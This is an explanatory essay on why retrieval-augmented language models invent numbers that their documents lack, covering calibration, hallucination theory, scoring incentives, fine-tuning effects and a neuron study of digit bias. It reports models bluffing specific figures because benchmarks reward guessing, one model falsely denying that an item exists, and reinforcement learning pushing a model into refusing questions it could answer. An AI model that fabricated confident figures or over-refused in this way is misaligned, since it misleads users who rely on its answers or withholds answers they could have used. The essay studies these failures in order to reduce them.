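# Invented domain figures in retrieval-augmented language models, and whether fine-tuning makes models readier to admit uncertainty

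## How a system with retrieved documents comes to state a figure that none of them contains

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a language model with a search step. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt, the text it receives as input. Lewis and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They combined what a model has learned in training, which is hard to inspect or revise, with a store of text that people can read and update. Companies now use RAG for customer support, where answers depend on the details of one business, and for legal research across large archives of past cases.

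A user may ask for a dose, a fee or a year's revenue when the retrieved documents discuss the drug, the contract or the company at length but do not contain the number. The system may return a number anyway. A popular remedy is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples from the field. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) set out to challenge what they describe as a common assumption, that such training improves reliability as well as fluency. For missing figures, this assumption implies that a model trained on the real work of accountants or doctors will be readier to admit that it does not have a number.

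### One question, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an analyst asks a RAG system for the third-quarter revenue of a company called Northmere Foods. The system's document collection holds Northmere's press releases, some analysts' notes and transcripts of calls with investors.

Anthropic's engineering guide *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes the usual preparation. Before any question arrives, the system splits every document into chunks of at most a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the analyst asks a question, the system turns it into a vector too and finds the chunks with the closest vectors, often measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Many systems also run a keyword search, because embeddings can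 miss an exact string such as an error code.

The search passes on the *k* chunks most similar to the query, whether or not any of them holds an answer, and *k* is often between 5 and 20. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) treats this selection as the main decision in the pipeline. For the analyst, the search finds three chunks about Northmere's revenue, none of which gives the amount. A press release reports that third-quarter revenue grew 12 percent on the year, led by frozen meals. An analyst's note compares that growth with the rest of the sector. In a call transcript, the finance chief expects growth to slow before Christmas.

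The retrieved documents may lack the figure because it was never in the collection, or because the search ranked the table containing it too low for the model to receive it. In Anthropic's tests on several kinds of text, standard embeddings left 5.7 percent of the relevant documents out of the top 20 chunks, and the best combination of methods still left out 1.9 percent.

Next the system pastes the chunks into a prompt. The template used with OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) opens with "Based on the following context, answer the question", followed by the chunks, the question and the word "Answer". It doesn't tell the model what to do if the context lacks the answer. Some developers add an instruction to use only the documents, or to decline to answer when the documents don't contain enough information.

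The model then generates text one token at a time. Given the prompt and the output so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the system picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Suppose the output has reached "Northmere's third-quarter revenue was $". Almost every fluent continuation now starts with a digit. The chunks contain no revenue figure, but the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) encode patterns from many sentences about company revenue, so the model can produce a plausible amount. This basic pipeline has no step that checks the digits against the chunks before the analyst reads the answer.

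### Three kinds of response

The answer to the analyst could take any of these forms, all constructed:

- An abstention: "The documents report 12 percent growth in the third quarter but do not give the revenue itself."
- A premise denial: "Northmere Foods did not disclose its revenue for the third quarter."
- A fabricated figure: "Northmere Foods had revenue of $48.6 million in the third quarter, up 12 percent."

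An abstention is a response stating that the model lacks the information. A premise denial is an unsupported claim that the thing the user asked about does not exist; three retrieved chunks cannot establish whether a company published something. A fabricated figure is a specific number, stated as fact, that neither the supplied text nor reliable knowledge in the model supports. A constructed figure is hard to catch because half of the sentence is true, and an analyst who checks the 12 percent against the press release will find it there.

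*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) records three different responses to one question about the video game *Minecraft*. The benchmark's unanswerable questions concern features that the game's wiki documented only after the document collection's cut-off date. The question here asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B responded that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B called copper horse armor "not a recognized item", put its protection at 0 and offered the figure for golden armor instead. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 without retrieval, but abstained when the prompt included passages.

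Researchers differ on whether a denial counts as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of work on abstention, defines it broadly as refusal to answer and includes refuting the query as one way to abstain. Thakur and colleagues separate the two because an item absent from old documents may exist by the time somebody asks about it. A model relying on those documents lacks the information needed to deny that the item exists, even when the denial is correct. When they rescored their data with denials counted as abstentions, their findings about retrieval held, but those about release dates and about letting models reason before answering changed.

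The narrower definition suits missing figures better. An analyst who reads the denial may conclude that Northmere withheld its revenue, whereas the abstention prompts the same analyst to look for it. Mixed responses, in which a model disclaims an answer and then gives one, also need a rule. The survey calls this partial abstention. Thakur and colleagues give no credit for an admission that comes with an unsupported answer, which seems right when the guess is a number that someone may copy into a spreadsheet.

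### Relevant text that does not answer the question

The Northmere chunks are on topic but do not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this condition. Let *Q* be the question and *C* the context, meaning the set of facts in the retrieved text. The pair (*Q*, *C*) has sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer *A′* to *Q* given the information in *C*. Otherwise the context is insufficient, as when the text is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or omits specialized knowledge the question requires.

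"Plausible" here means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks for a birthplace, even if it is false. One can therefore judge sufficiency without knowing the correct answer, which matters because nobody has it to hand in a working system. The phrase "given the information in *C*" is stricter, because it requires the answer to follow from the retrieved text. A revenue of $48.6 million is believable for a food company, but nothing in the three chunks leads to it.

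The definition does allow reasoning, in up to four steps, from facts that the text supplies. Growth rates show where the limit falls. If revenue grew by a fraction *g*, then

new revenue = (1 + *g*) × old revenue,

which is one equation with two unknowns. Growth of 12 percent fits a rise from $5 million to $5.6 million, and it fits a rise from $500 million to $560 million equally well. Supply the old revenue and the context becomes sufficient. Anthropic's guide happens to contain such a case: a chunk reports growth of 3 percent over the previous quarter, and an added note puts the previous quarter's revenue at $314 million, so the new figure must be about $323 million.

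Ambiguity can also make a context insufficient. In an example from Joren and colleagues, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since Texas also has a Paris. Two undated revenue figures for Northmere would be insufficient for the analyst for the same reason.

A passage can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the same research, illustrates this with a question about the web's "error 404". The question asks which famous laboratory housed the room 404 that supposedly gave the error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient whether or not the story is true. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page, perhaps because of a typo in the address, is highly relevant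 but insufficient. Because the search step selects for similarity to the question, the model is more likely to receive a passage like this than an irrelevant one.

### What the model knows, and how sure it is

Joren and colleagues found that models often answer correctly even when the context is insufficient. One reason is parametric knowledge, which is what a model can produce from its weights without any document in the prompt. If Northmere were among the world's largest companies, its revenue for past years would appear in many training documents, and a model might well reproduce it. For a recent quarter at an obscure firm, the weights may hold little beyond the usual size and format of such figures, but a figure produced from these would look just like a recalled one.

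A dependable measure of confidence would help to separate invented figures from correct ones. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the standard comparison with weather forecasting in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It should rain on about 70 percent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Researchers often measure how far a model departs from this match with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gives 100 revenue figures at 90 percent confidence and 60 are right, that bin has a gap of 30 percentage points.

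Obtaining a confidence score for free-form text takes some work. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, mention asking the model to state a probability, training a separate estimator, and sampling repeatedly. They also distinguish confidence, which applies to one answer, from uncertainty, which is the spread of belief over all possible answers. If ten runs of the analyst's question produced ten different revenues, uncertainty would be high and the model would do better to abstain.

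Models can also over-abstain, which means declining questions they could have answered correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) offered models "Unknown" as an option, collected the questions on which they chose it, and reran those questions without the option. Accuracy averaged around 66 percent, where random guessing would have scored 50. If the models knew some answers and guessed blindly at the rest, they knew about a third, which is a real loss, but most of the abstentions were reasonable. Any test of whether training makes a model more honest about gaps in its knowledge therefore has to include answerable questions, because otherwise a model that declined everything would get the best score.

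### Fine-tuning, and what counts as a real example

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that the company is now winding down, describes the procedure. A developer assembles pairs, each with an example prompt and the output the developer wants, and the training process updates the model's weights to produce outputs like those. The guide accepts as few as 10 pairs and recommends starting with 50. In the standard form, training raises the probability of each token in the target output, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a target *y* and a prompt *x*, it minimizes

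−Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁).

No term in this sum measures whether *x* contains the facts in *y*. If a training pair has the three Northmere chunks in the prompt and a revenue figure in the target, training makes that figure more probable even if none of the chunks contains it.

The effect of fine-tuning then depends on the target responses. In answer-only fine-tuning, every target gives an answer. In abstention fine-tuning, some targets are "I don't know" or an equivalent, or the training process rewards abstaining over answering wrongly. Joren and colleagues built training sets of both kinds from one pool of 2,000 questions. One version kept every answer, while others replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know".

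Both kinds carry risks, which OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes. If 60 percent of the training responses decline to answer but only 5 percent should do so in use, the model will probably refuse far too often. If the responses contain details missing from the preceding conversation, the model may learn to invent such details. Hu and colleagues describe the same problem as a dilemma, in which teaching a model to say "I don't know" can make it withhold what it knows, while training it only on correct answers pushes it to guess.

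"Real examples" usually means material that a profession has produced, such as past reports, patient or client records, and answers written by practitioners. OpenAI's guide recommends historical, expert or logged data. The phrase can also cover some synthetic data. Li and Liu trained on pairs derived from public financial texts, so the language came from the field although no practitioner wrote the pairs.

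People who write genuine records mostly have the facts. An accountant who writes that revenue was $48.6 million has the ledger open, and a doctor who notes a dose has seen the chart. When a developer turns such a document into a training pair, the prompt often omits the ledger or chart, so the target contains a figure that nothing in the prompt supports. Finished reports also seldom record what their writers could not find out. A collection of real examples is therefore likely to contain only examples that give an answer, unless someone deliberately adds cases where information is missing.

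### Two opposite meanings of a higher threshold

People sometimes say that fine-tuning "raises the threshold for admitting uncertainty". This could mean that the model needs more provocation before it admits uncertainty, and so admits it less often, or that it needs more confidence before it answers, and so admits uncertainty more often. The training is intended to have the second effect. The term *answering threshold*, meaning the confidence a model needs before it answers, avoids the ambiguity. A model with a higher answering threshold abstains more often and guesses less.

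Models behave as if they had such a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence in each answer. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77 percent, and it became gradually more likely to answer as that confidence rose. The prompt had urged caution ("better to be safe than sorry"), so the 77 percent figure applies only to GPT-4o under that instruction. Models also differ in how often they abstain, and Llama 3.1 70B did so on only 4 percent of the questions.

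In the same experiment, GPT-4o got 63.7 percent of the questions right and 36.3 percent wrong when it could not abstain. When it could, it got 30.0 percent right and 13.4 percent wrong, and abstained on the other 56.6 percent. The option to abstain thus reduced wrong answers by about 63 percent and correct ones by about 53 percent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, and an invented dose may be very harmful.

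The question is whether fine-tuning on real examples from a field raises a model's answering threshold, so that it abstains more when the context is insufficient, or lowers it, so that it guesses more. If a fine-tuned model abstains less than before, its threshold may have dropped, or its confidence may have risen without any gain in accuracy. Either change would give the analyst more invented revenue figures, and telling them apart requires measuring the model's confidence as well as counting its answers.

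## Theory: why a gap is filled with a likely number, and when admitting ignorance pays

### A spread of plausible figures

The three chunks about Northmere Foods leave out its revenue, but they narrow down what the figure could be. It is a sum of money for one quarter, probably in dollars, and a company that analysts follow is more likely to take in tens of millions than tens of thousands. A language model can produce a believable figure from such clues, as could anyone who had read enough such reports.

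Much smaller models could already predict a likely number from the surrounding words. In *Numeracy for Language Models*, Spithourakis and Riedel (2018) trained neural networks on clinical records from the London Chest Hospital and compared the most probable number with the one in the record. Their best network had a median error of about 14 percent, compared with 52 percent for a baseline that always guessed the median number. On paragraphs from scientific papers, where numbers span many more orders of magnitude, no network had a median error below 52 percent. How far the surrounding words narrow down a number therefore depends on the field. Even a figure within 14 percent of the truth may look right in a patient's notes and still be wrong.

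In larger models, the spread of possible numbers exists before the model writes the first digit. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) had Meta's Llama 2 7B continue series of numbers. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the model's next number from its internal activations. The probe got the order of magnitude right more than 90 percent of the time and tracked how widely the model's answers varied over repeated samples. The inputs contained only numbers, so the spread could be wider or narrower for a company's revenue in ordinary prose.

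A model that writes a number digit by digit gives it the probability

*p*(*d₁*) × *p*(*d₂* | *d₁*) × *p*(*d₃* | *d₁*, *d₂*) × …

Suppose the model has begun its response to the analyst with "Northmere's third-quarter revenue was $". It assigns a probability of 0.40 to 4 as the first digit, 0.50 to 8 after the 4, and 0.60 to ".6 million" after 48. The figure $48.6 million then has probability 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.12. Even if no other figure is more likely, other revenues have a combined probability of 0.88, although each of the three steps had a probability of at least 0.40.

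Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, produces $48.6 million every time. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities produces it in about 12 of 100 runs and other figures in the rest. Either way, the analyst sees the text but not the probabilities.

The model has to choose an abstention earlier, at the start of the response, where the alternative is all the figures combined. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.30 to one particular sentence admitting the gap and 0.70 to answers that state a revenue, all of which open with the word "Northmere's". The likeliest complete answer with a revenue has probability 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.084, well below the abstention's 0.30. Greedy decoding still starts with "Northmere's", because that word begins hundreds of different revenue answers whose probabilities add up to 0.70. Once the sentence reaches the dollar sign, it can't naturally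 turn into an abstention.

Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know". In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Why training on true text still produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the distribution of a huge body of text. They assume that all of this text is true, since false text would only make the errors worse. They don't attribute the errors to writing one word at a time, because people also produce one word at a time, and any probability distribution over whole texts implies a distribution over the ways to finish a sentence.

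They compare generating statements with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Make a pile in which half the statements come from the training distribution *p* and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and sort it into valid and invalid. A language model can do the sorting if one accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*| and rejects the others. Call the model's distribution *p̂*, its rate of generating errors err, and its rate of mistakes in sorting err_iiv. Then

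err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here *δ* is the gap between the probabilities that *p̂* and *p* give to the set of accepted statements.

The inequality takes only a few steps to prove. Since half the pile is errors and half is valid statements, 2 × err_iiv equals the share of errors that the sorter accepts plus the share of valid statements that it rejects.

- Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates one of them.
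- The share of valid statements rejected is within *δ* of the model's total probability on rejected statements. That total consists of its probability on rejected errors, plus at most 1/|*E*| for each rejected valid statement, or |*V*|/|*E*| in all.

Adding the two gives 2 × err_iiv ≤ err + |*V*|/|*E*| + *δ*, which rearranges to the bound.

The subtracted terms are small for a missing figure. If Northmere's revenue could be anything from $10.0 million to $99.9 million in steps of $0.1 million, there are 899 wrong figures and two valid responses, the right figure and "I don't know". The bound for prompted models subtracts the ratio of valid responses to wrong ones, which is 2/899, or about 0.002. It also subtracts *δ*, a weak measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. If *δ* were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down together would lower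 the training loss, and training should already have made such a simple improvement. So a base model (one that has had only pretraining) will generate false revenue statements if it cannot tell them from true ones.

How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text repeats. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the chance that the next item drawn from a source is one never seen before is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. A base model can only guess at an arbitrary fact that it never met in training. Let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number *N* of training examples. With probability of at least 99 percent,

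err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E_c*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where min|*E_c*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Take birthdays, with 364 wrong answers each, a singleton rate of 20 percent and 100 million training examples. The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model errs on at least 18 percent of questions, less *δ*. The bound is also nearly tight, since a calibrated learning algorithm exists whose error rate is scarcely above sr.

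The theorem covers arbitrary facts, where each answer is drawn at random, independently of the other answers. Birthdays fit this well. Revenue fits only in part, because the industry and the previous quarter narrow the range. No pattern determines the remaining digits, though, and a small firm's figure may appear in a single press release. A drug dose is probably less arbitrary, because manufacturers sell a few standard strengths and a guess among them will sometimes be right. Under the definition used here, a lucky guess at a dose is still a fabricated figure, whereas Kalai and colleagues count only false statements as errors.

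The 2025 theorem also defines its terms differently from the framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, which the theoretical paper *Innovation* (2026) uses. In the 2024 framework, a model generates text without a prompt, and a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Even a true statement would count as a hallucination if it wasn't in the encyclopedia. The 2025 theorem adds prompts and "I don't know" responses, which brings it closer to a RAG system. It still doesn't model an answer that the reader could work out from text in the prompt, so it bears on what the weights supply once retrieval has failed.

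Invented figures are still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it combined a database of questions and answers with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound implies only that such a system has a large *δ*, meaning it does not match the distribution of ordinary text. Post-training can move a model in that direction if the scoring favors it.

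### When a guess pays

Most scoring does not reward a model for admitting ignorance. A correct answer typically earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric under which "I don't know" may still score below a fairly good answer containing invented facts. Retrieval does not change the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average when the search fails to find the answer.

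They propose charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence level stated in the instructions. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when this expression is positive. Multiplying through by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and the *pt* terms cancel to leave *p* > *t*. The penalty therefore sets the answering threshold at exactly *t*. For the $48.6 million guess, with *p* = 0.12, the averages are:

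| Confidence required (*t*) | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score of the guess | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or nothing) | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.76 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.52 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.80 | 0 |

(The September 2025 preprint gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer the penalty from the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. In the experiment described earlier, GPT-4o reached that point at about 77 percent confidence. If that confidence was accurate, the model behaved as though a wrong answer carried a penalty of 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, points.

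A vaguer answer may meet a confidence threshold that a precise one does not. If the model is 95 percent sure that Northmere's revenue was in the tens of millions, saying so scores an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 under the 0.75 rule. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it gives the most useful response in which it is at least *t* confident. They note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn."

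Ideally the penalty would match the harm of a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks because harm varies with the application and the user. The developer of a tool for one hospital or one accounting firm can set such a penalty more easily, because the tool's users face fairly similar risks.

### Why training on the scoring rule can go wrong

The derivation assumes a test-taker that works out the best response to each question. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a model's weights step by step to raise its average reward. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that under some conditions this process leads a model to refuse nearly every question.

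Let *a* be the probability that the model answers a question, and let *v* be the adjustable quantity that determines it, with *a* = 1/(1 + e^−*v*). If answering earns *m* points on average and abstaining earns 0, the expected reward is *am*, and its slope with respect to *v* is *a*(1 − *a*)*m*. As *a* approaches 0, so does the slope. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model to stop this kind of drift. Che and colleagues found that the penalty's slope with respect to *v* has the same factor *a*(1 − *a*), so it also approaches 0 as *a* does.

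The drift starts when a model would lose points on average by answering every question, as an overconfident model will under a stiff penalty. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, losing points on the ones it gets wrong also makes it less likely to answer the ones it gets right. Meanwhile its average reward climbs from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching the training curve sees improvement. In a live test, a model of 1.5 billion parameters stopped, within ten training steps, answering questions it could still solve. The full proof requires simplifying assumptions that an ordinary transformer does not meet, so the live test is more relevant to practice.

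Another fault comes from a common training shortcut, used in some methods, which generates a group of responses to each question and rescales their rewards by the spread within the group. Once the model rarely answers, this rescaling cancels the effect of the penalty's size on the confidence threshold for answering. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold should be 0.82, but training then encourages answers at any confidence above 0.50.

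Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and also report a confidence *c*. Training scores the report by 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average score is highest at *c* = *q*, so training rewards honest reporting. The software applies the threshold only when the system is in use. For Northmere, the model would produce $48.6 million with a confidence of 0.12, and the software would show the analyst an abstention instead.

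### Training on answers the model could not have known

Ordinary fine-tuning involves no penalties. It is a form of behavior cloning, which *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* describes as maximizing likelihood over human expert demonstrations. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a public lecture in April 2023 that this can teach a model to make things up. Berkeley News released the lecture as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

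According to The Decoder's report on his lecture, Schulman pictures a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on the graph. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the target is "Sci-Fi". That fact is already in the graph, so the model learns to output a fact it has stored. Another example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If *Solo* is not in the graph, the model learns to answer even when the graph lacks the answer. Both targets are correct, so checking the training data for accuracy would not reveal the problem, and the people who write the examples don't know which facts the graph contains.

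Goldberg (2023) gave a longer version of the argument and distinguished two possible effects of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorize that one question-answer pair, which is harmless but useless, or it may generalize and learn to supply answers without knowledge. Goldberg considers the argument provable. It does establish that the training target is a bad one, but experiments are needed to find out how often models generalize from it.

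A developer also lacks the information needed to put "I don't know" in the right training targets, which is knowledge of which questions the model cannot answer. Teaching the model to decline every question about people, for example, is a poor substitute for teaching it to decline the questions it cannot answer. A model trained to copy a stronger model's responses learns to answer when only the stronger model knows the fact, and to abstain when only the stronger model doesn't. Goldberg and Schulman both favor reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own responses. Goldberg adds that if a model never says "I don't know", there are no abstentions to reward, so it first needs some supervised examples of abstention.

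Goldberg applied the argument to questions that a model answers from memory and thought supervised training very effective for tasks grounded in a supplied text. RAG is a grounded task as long as the retrieved text contains the answer. If the training target gives a revenue figure that the chunks lack, the model can match it only from its weights or by guessing, and Schulman's problem returns. This is easier to fix in RAG because a developer can search the chunks for the figure and change the target to an abstention if it is missing, whereas the contents of a model's weights are hard to list.

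### Predictions for each kind of fine-tuning

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the idea into a more exact hypothesis. Some fine-tuning examples are unfamiliar, meaning that they need facts the pretrained model lacks. The model cannot learn a rule that leads from these questions to their answers, but it can still lower its training loss by learning which responses such questions tend to receive. Kang and colleagues call the result a blind guess, the single distribution *P* that minimizes the total loss over the unfamiliar examples regardless of the question:

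*P*_unf = arg min_*P* Σ *L*(*P*, *sᵢ*),

where *sᵢ* is the training signal for example *i*. They predict that the model falls back on this guess when it meets an unfamiliar question in use, and their experiments with Llama 2 7B fit the prediction.

When a model doesn't know the answer, it minimizes the usual training loss by giving each response a probability equal to that response's frequency among the unfamiliar training examples. If those examples are the revenues of small food companies, the model should answer a question about an unknown food company with a revenue typical of the industry. Fine-tuning on real examples that always give an answer would then lower the model's threshold for answering, and might also make its invented figures harder to spot.

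Abstention fine-tuning should teach a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing if the "I don't know" targets fall on unfamiliar examples. If the same number of targets were scattered at random, the model should abstain at a similar rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions, losing correct answers and gaining little protection against invented ones. For RAG, the equivalent is to put the targets on examples whose context is insufficient. The hypothesis leaves open whether a model trained this way learns to detect that a figure is missing from its prompt, or only that a question is obscure.

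When fine-tuning uses rewards, whether a model should abstain depends on the points for each outcome. In one scheme, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering and abstaining have the same expected score when 2*p* = 3(1 − *p*), or *p* = 0.6, so the model should abstain below that. In their other scheme, abstaining also scored −3, so guessing was at least as good as abstaining at any confidence. A developer who fine-tunes for accuracy alone creates the same incentive to guess.

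### Whether the confidence is good enough to use

All these thresholds depend on the model's confidence matching how often it is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70 percent of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its training loss, so pretraining should already have done this, provided the model can tell from the question how its own answers will be distributed.

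They tested this in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics. For each question they drew 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version also trained on preferences between responses was much worse calibrated. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration on the mathematics questions, sometimes by making models underconfident.

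A model can be calibrated in this sense and still guess every time. If it was fine-tuned only on answers, it could assign $48.6 million an accurate probability of 0.12 and still give a figure every time, because none of its training responses abstained. Supervised answer-only fine-tuning should therefore lower the model's threshold for answering more than it distorts its confidence, and sampling the model repeatedly might still expose the guess. Reinforcement learning and preference training are more likely to inflate the confidence itself. This distinction between training methods is not strict, however. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models were less calibrated than their base models in every language it covered. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also applies only to questions like those in training,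 and a few hundred domain examples may not resemble the questions that users ask.

Good calibration is not sufficient either. A model that gave every revenue figure a confidence of 30 percent, and was right 30 percent of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help separate correct figures from incorrect ones. Stated confidence can also be inconsistent. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that responses giving the same answer to a question came with different confidence scores.

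For retrieval, *CalibraRL* (2026) found that answers with higher confidence tended to be right more often. But the model was heavily overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.318. Many of its wrong answers had confidence above 0.8, so a system that required confidence of at least 0.75 would have shown them to the user.

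## Measurements inside models: where an invented number comes from

The theory predicts that a model will fill a gap with a likely number, but it explains little about how the model produces it. Researchers can record a model's internal activity while it writes an answer, and they can also alter it. A recording can only show a correlation, for example that some component is more active when the model makes things up. If altering the component changes the answer, that is much better evidence that the component plays a part.

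Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, which each layer adds to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including the retrieved text. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time and hold much of the model's parametric knowledge. If the chunks about Northmere Foods contained its revenue, attention heads would have to carry the figure to the answer. Because the chunks lack it, the feed-forward layers are the obvious place to look for the source of the $48.6 million.

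### A bias towards small digits

In many collections of real numbers, 1 is the commonest leading digit. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit *d* as

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*),

which is about 30 percent for 1 and under 5 percent for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, asked whether language models pick up this skew in training and make mistakes because of it. They counted digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text for the open OLMo models, and the frequencies followed Benford's law closely.

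A model that favors the digit 1 on everyday questions may be right, because 1 is also more common in the true answers. Shao and colleagues therefore built a test whose correct answers contain every digit from 0 to 9 equally often, so each digit should make up about 10 percent of a model's output. The test has seven kinds of arithmetic problem, such as multiplication, linear equations and finding the next term of a sequence, with over 1,000 examples of each. All the models they tested wrote too many small digits. When Mistral 7B got an answer wrong, its first wrong digit was skewed even further towards small values.

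To find the source of the preference for 1, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after any layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. On problems where the model was very uncertain, the preference emerged only in the last few layers. In those layers, the digit preferences of the residual stream closely tracked the output of the feed-forward layers and hardly tracked attention. The researchers then scored every feed-forward neuron, a single unit within such a layer, by how strongly it favors each digit. Summed over a whole model, these scores had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the OLMo training text. The match is close, but it covers only ten digits, and the OLMo text is a stand-in for whatever Llama or Mistral was trained on.

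So far this is all correlation. For the intervention, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most favored the digit 1. They did so only while the model was writing digits, and allowed nothing but digits at those steps. These are the results for one task, evaluating a function at a given point:

| Model | Share of 1s before | Share of 1s after | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers broken |
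|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.26% | 11.23% | 1.36% | +0.23 | 1.13% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.63% | 11.54% | 1.22% | +0.16 | 1.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.45% | 14.93% | 3.49% | +1.22 | 2.27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.66% | 12.42% | 1.69% | −0.40 | 2.09% |

(Repaired and broken answers are shares of all test problems. The last column follows from the two before it.)

The share of 1s fell for all four models on all four tasks in the pruning experiment, which is good evidence that these neurons influence which digit a model writes. The evidence that they cause wrong answers is weaker. Shao and colleagues argue that repairs to multi-step problems are unlikely to be coincidences, and some of their examples are persuasive. In one, pruning changed a stray −5241 in the working back to the correct −5240. But pruning also broke correct answers, which offset most of the repairs, and in Gemma it broke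 more answers than it repaired. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task and fell in four, never by as much as 1.5 points. Disturbing a model in almost any way might correct some answers and break others, and the main results include no comparison with switching off random neurons. Shao and colleagues also do not claim that skewed text causes the bias, because showing that would require changing the training data.

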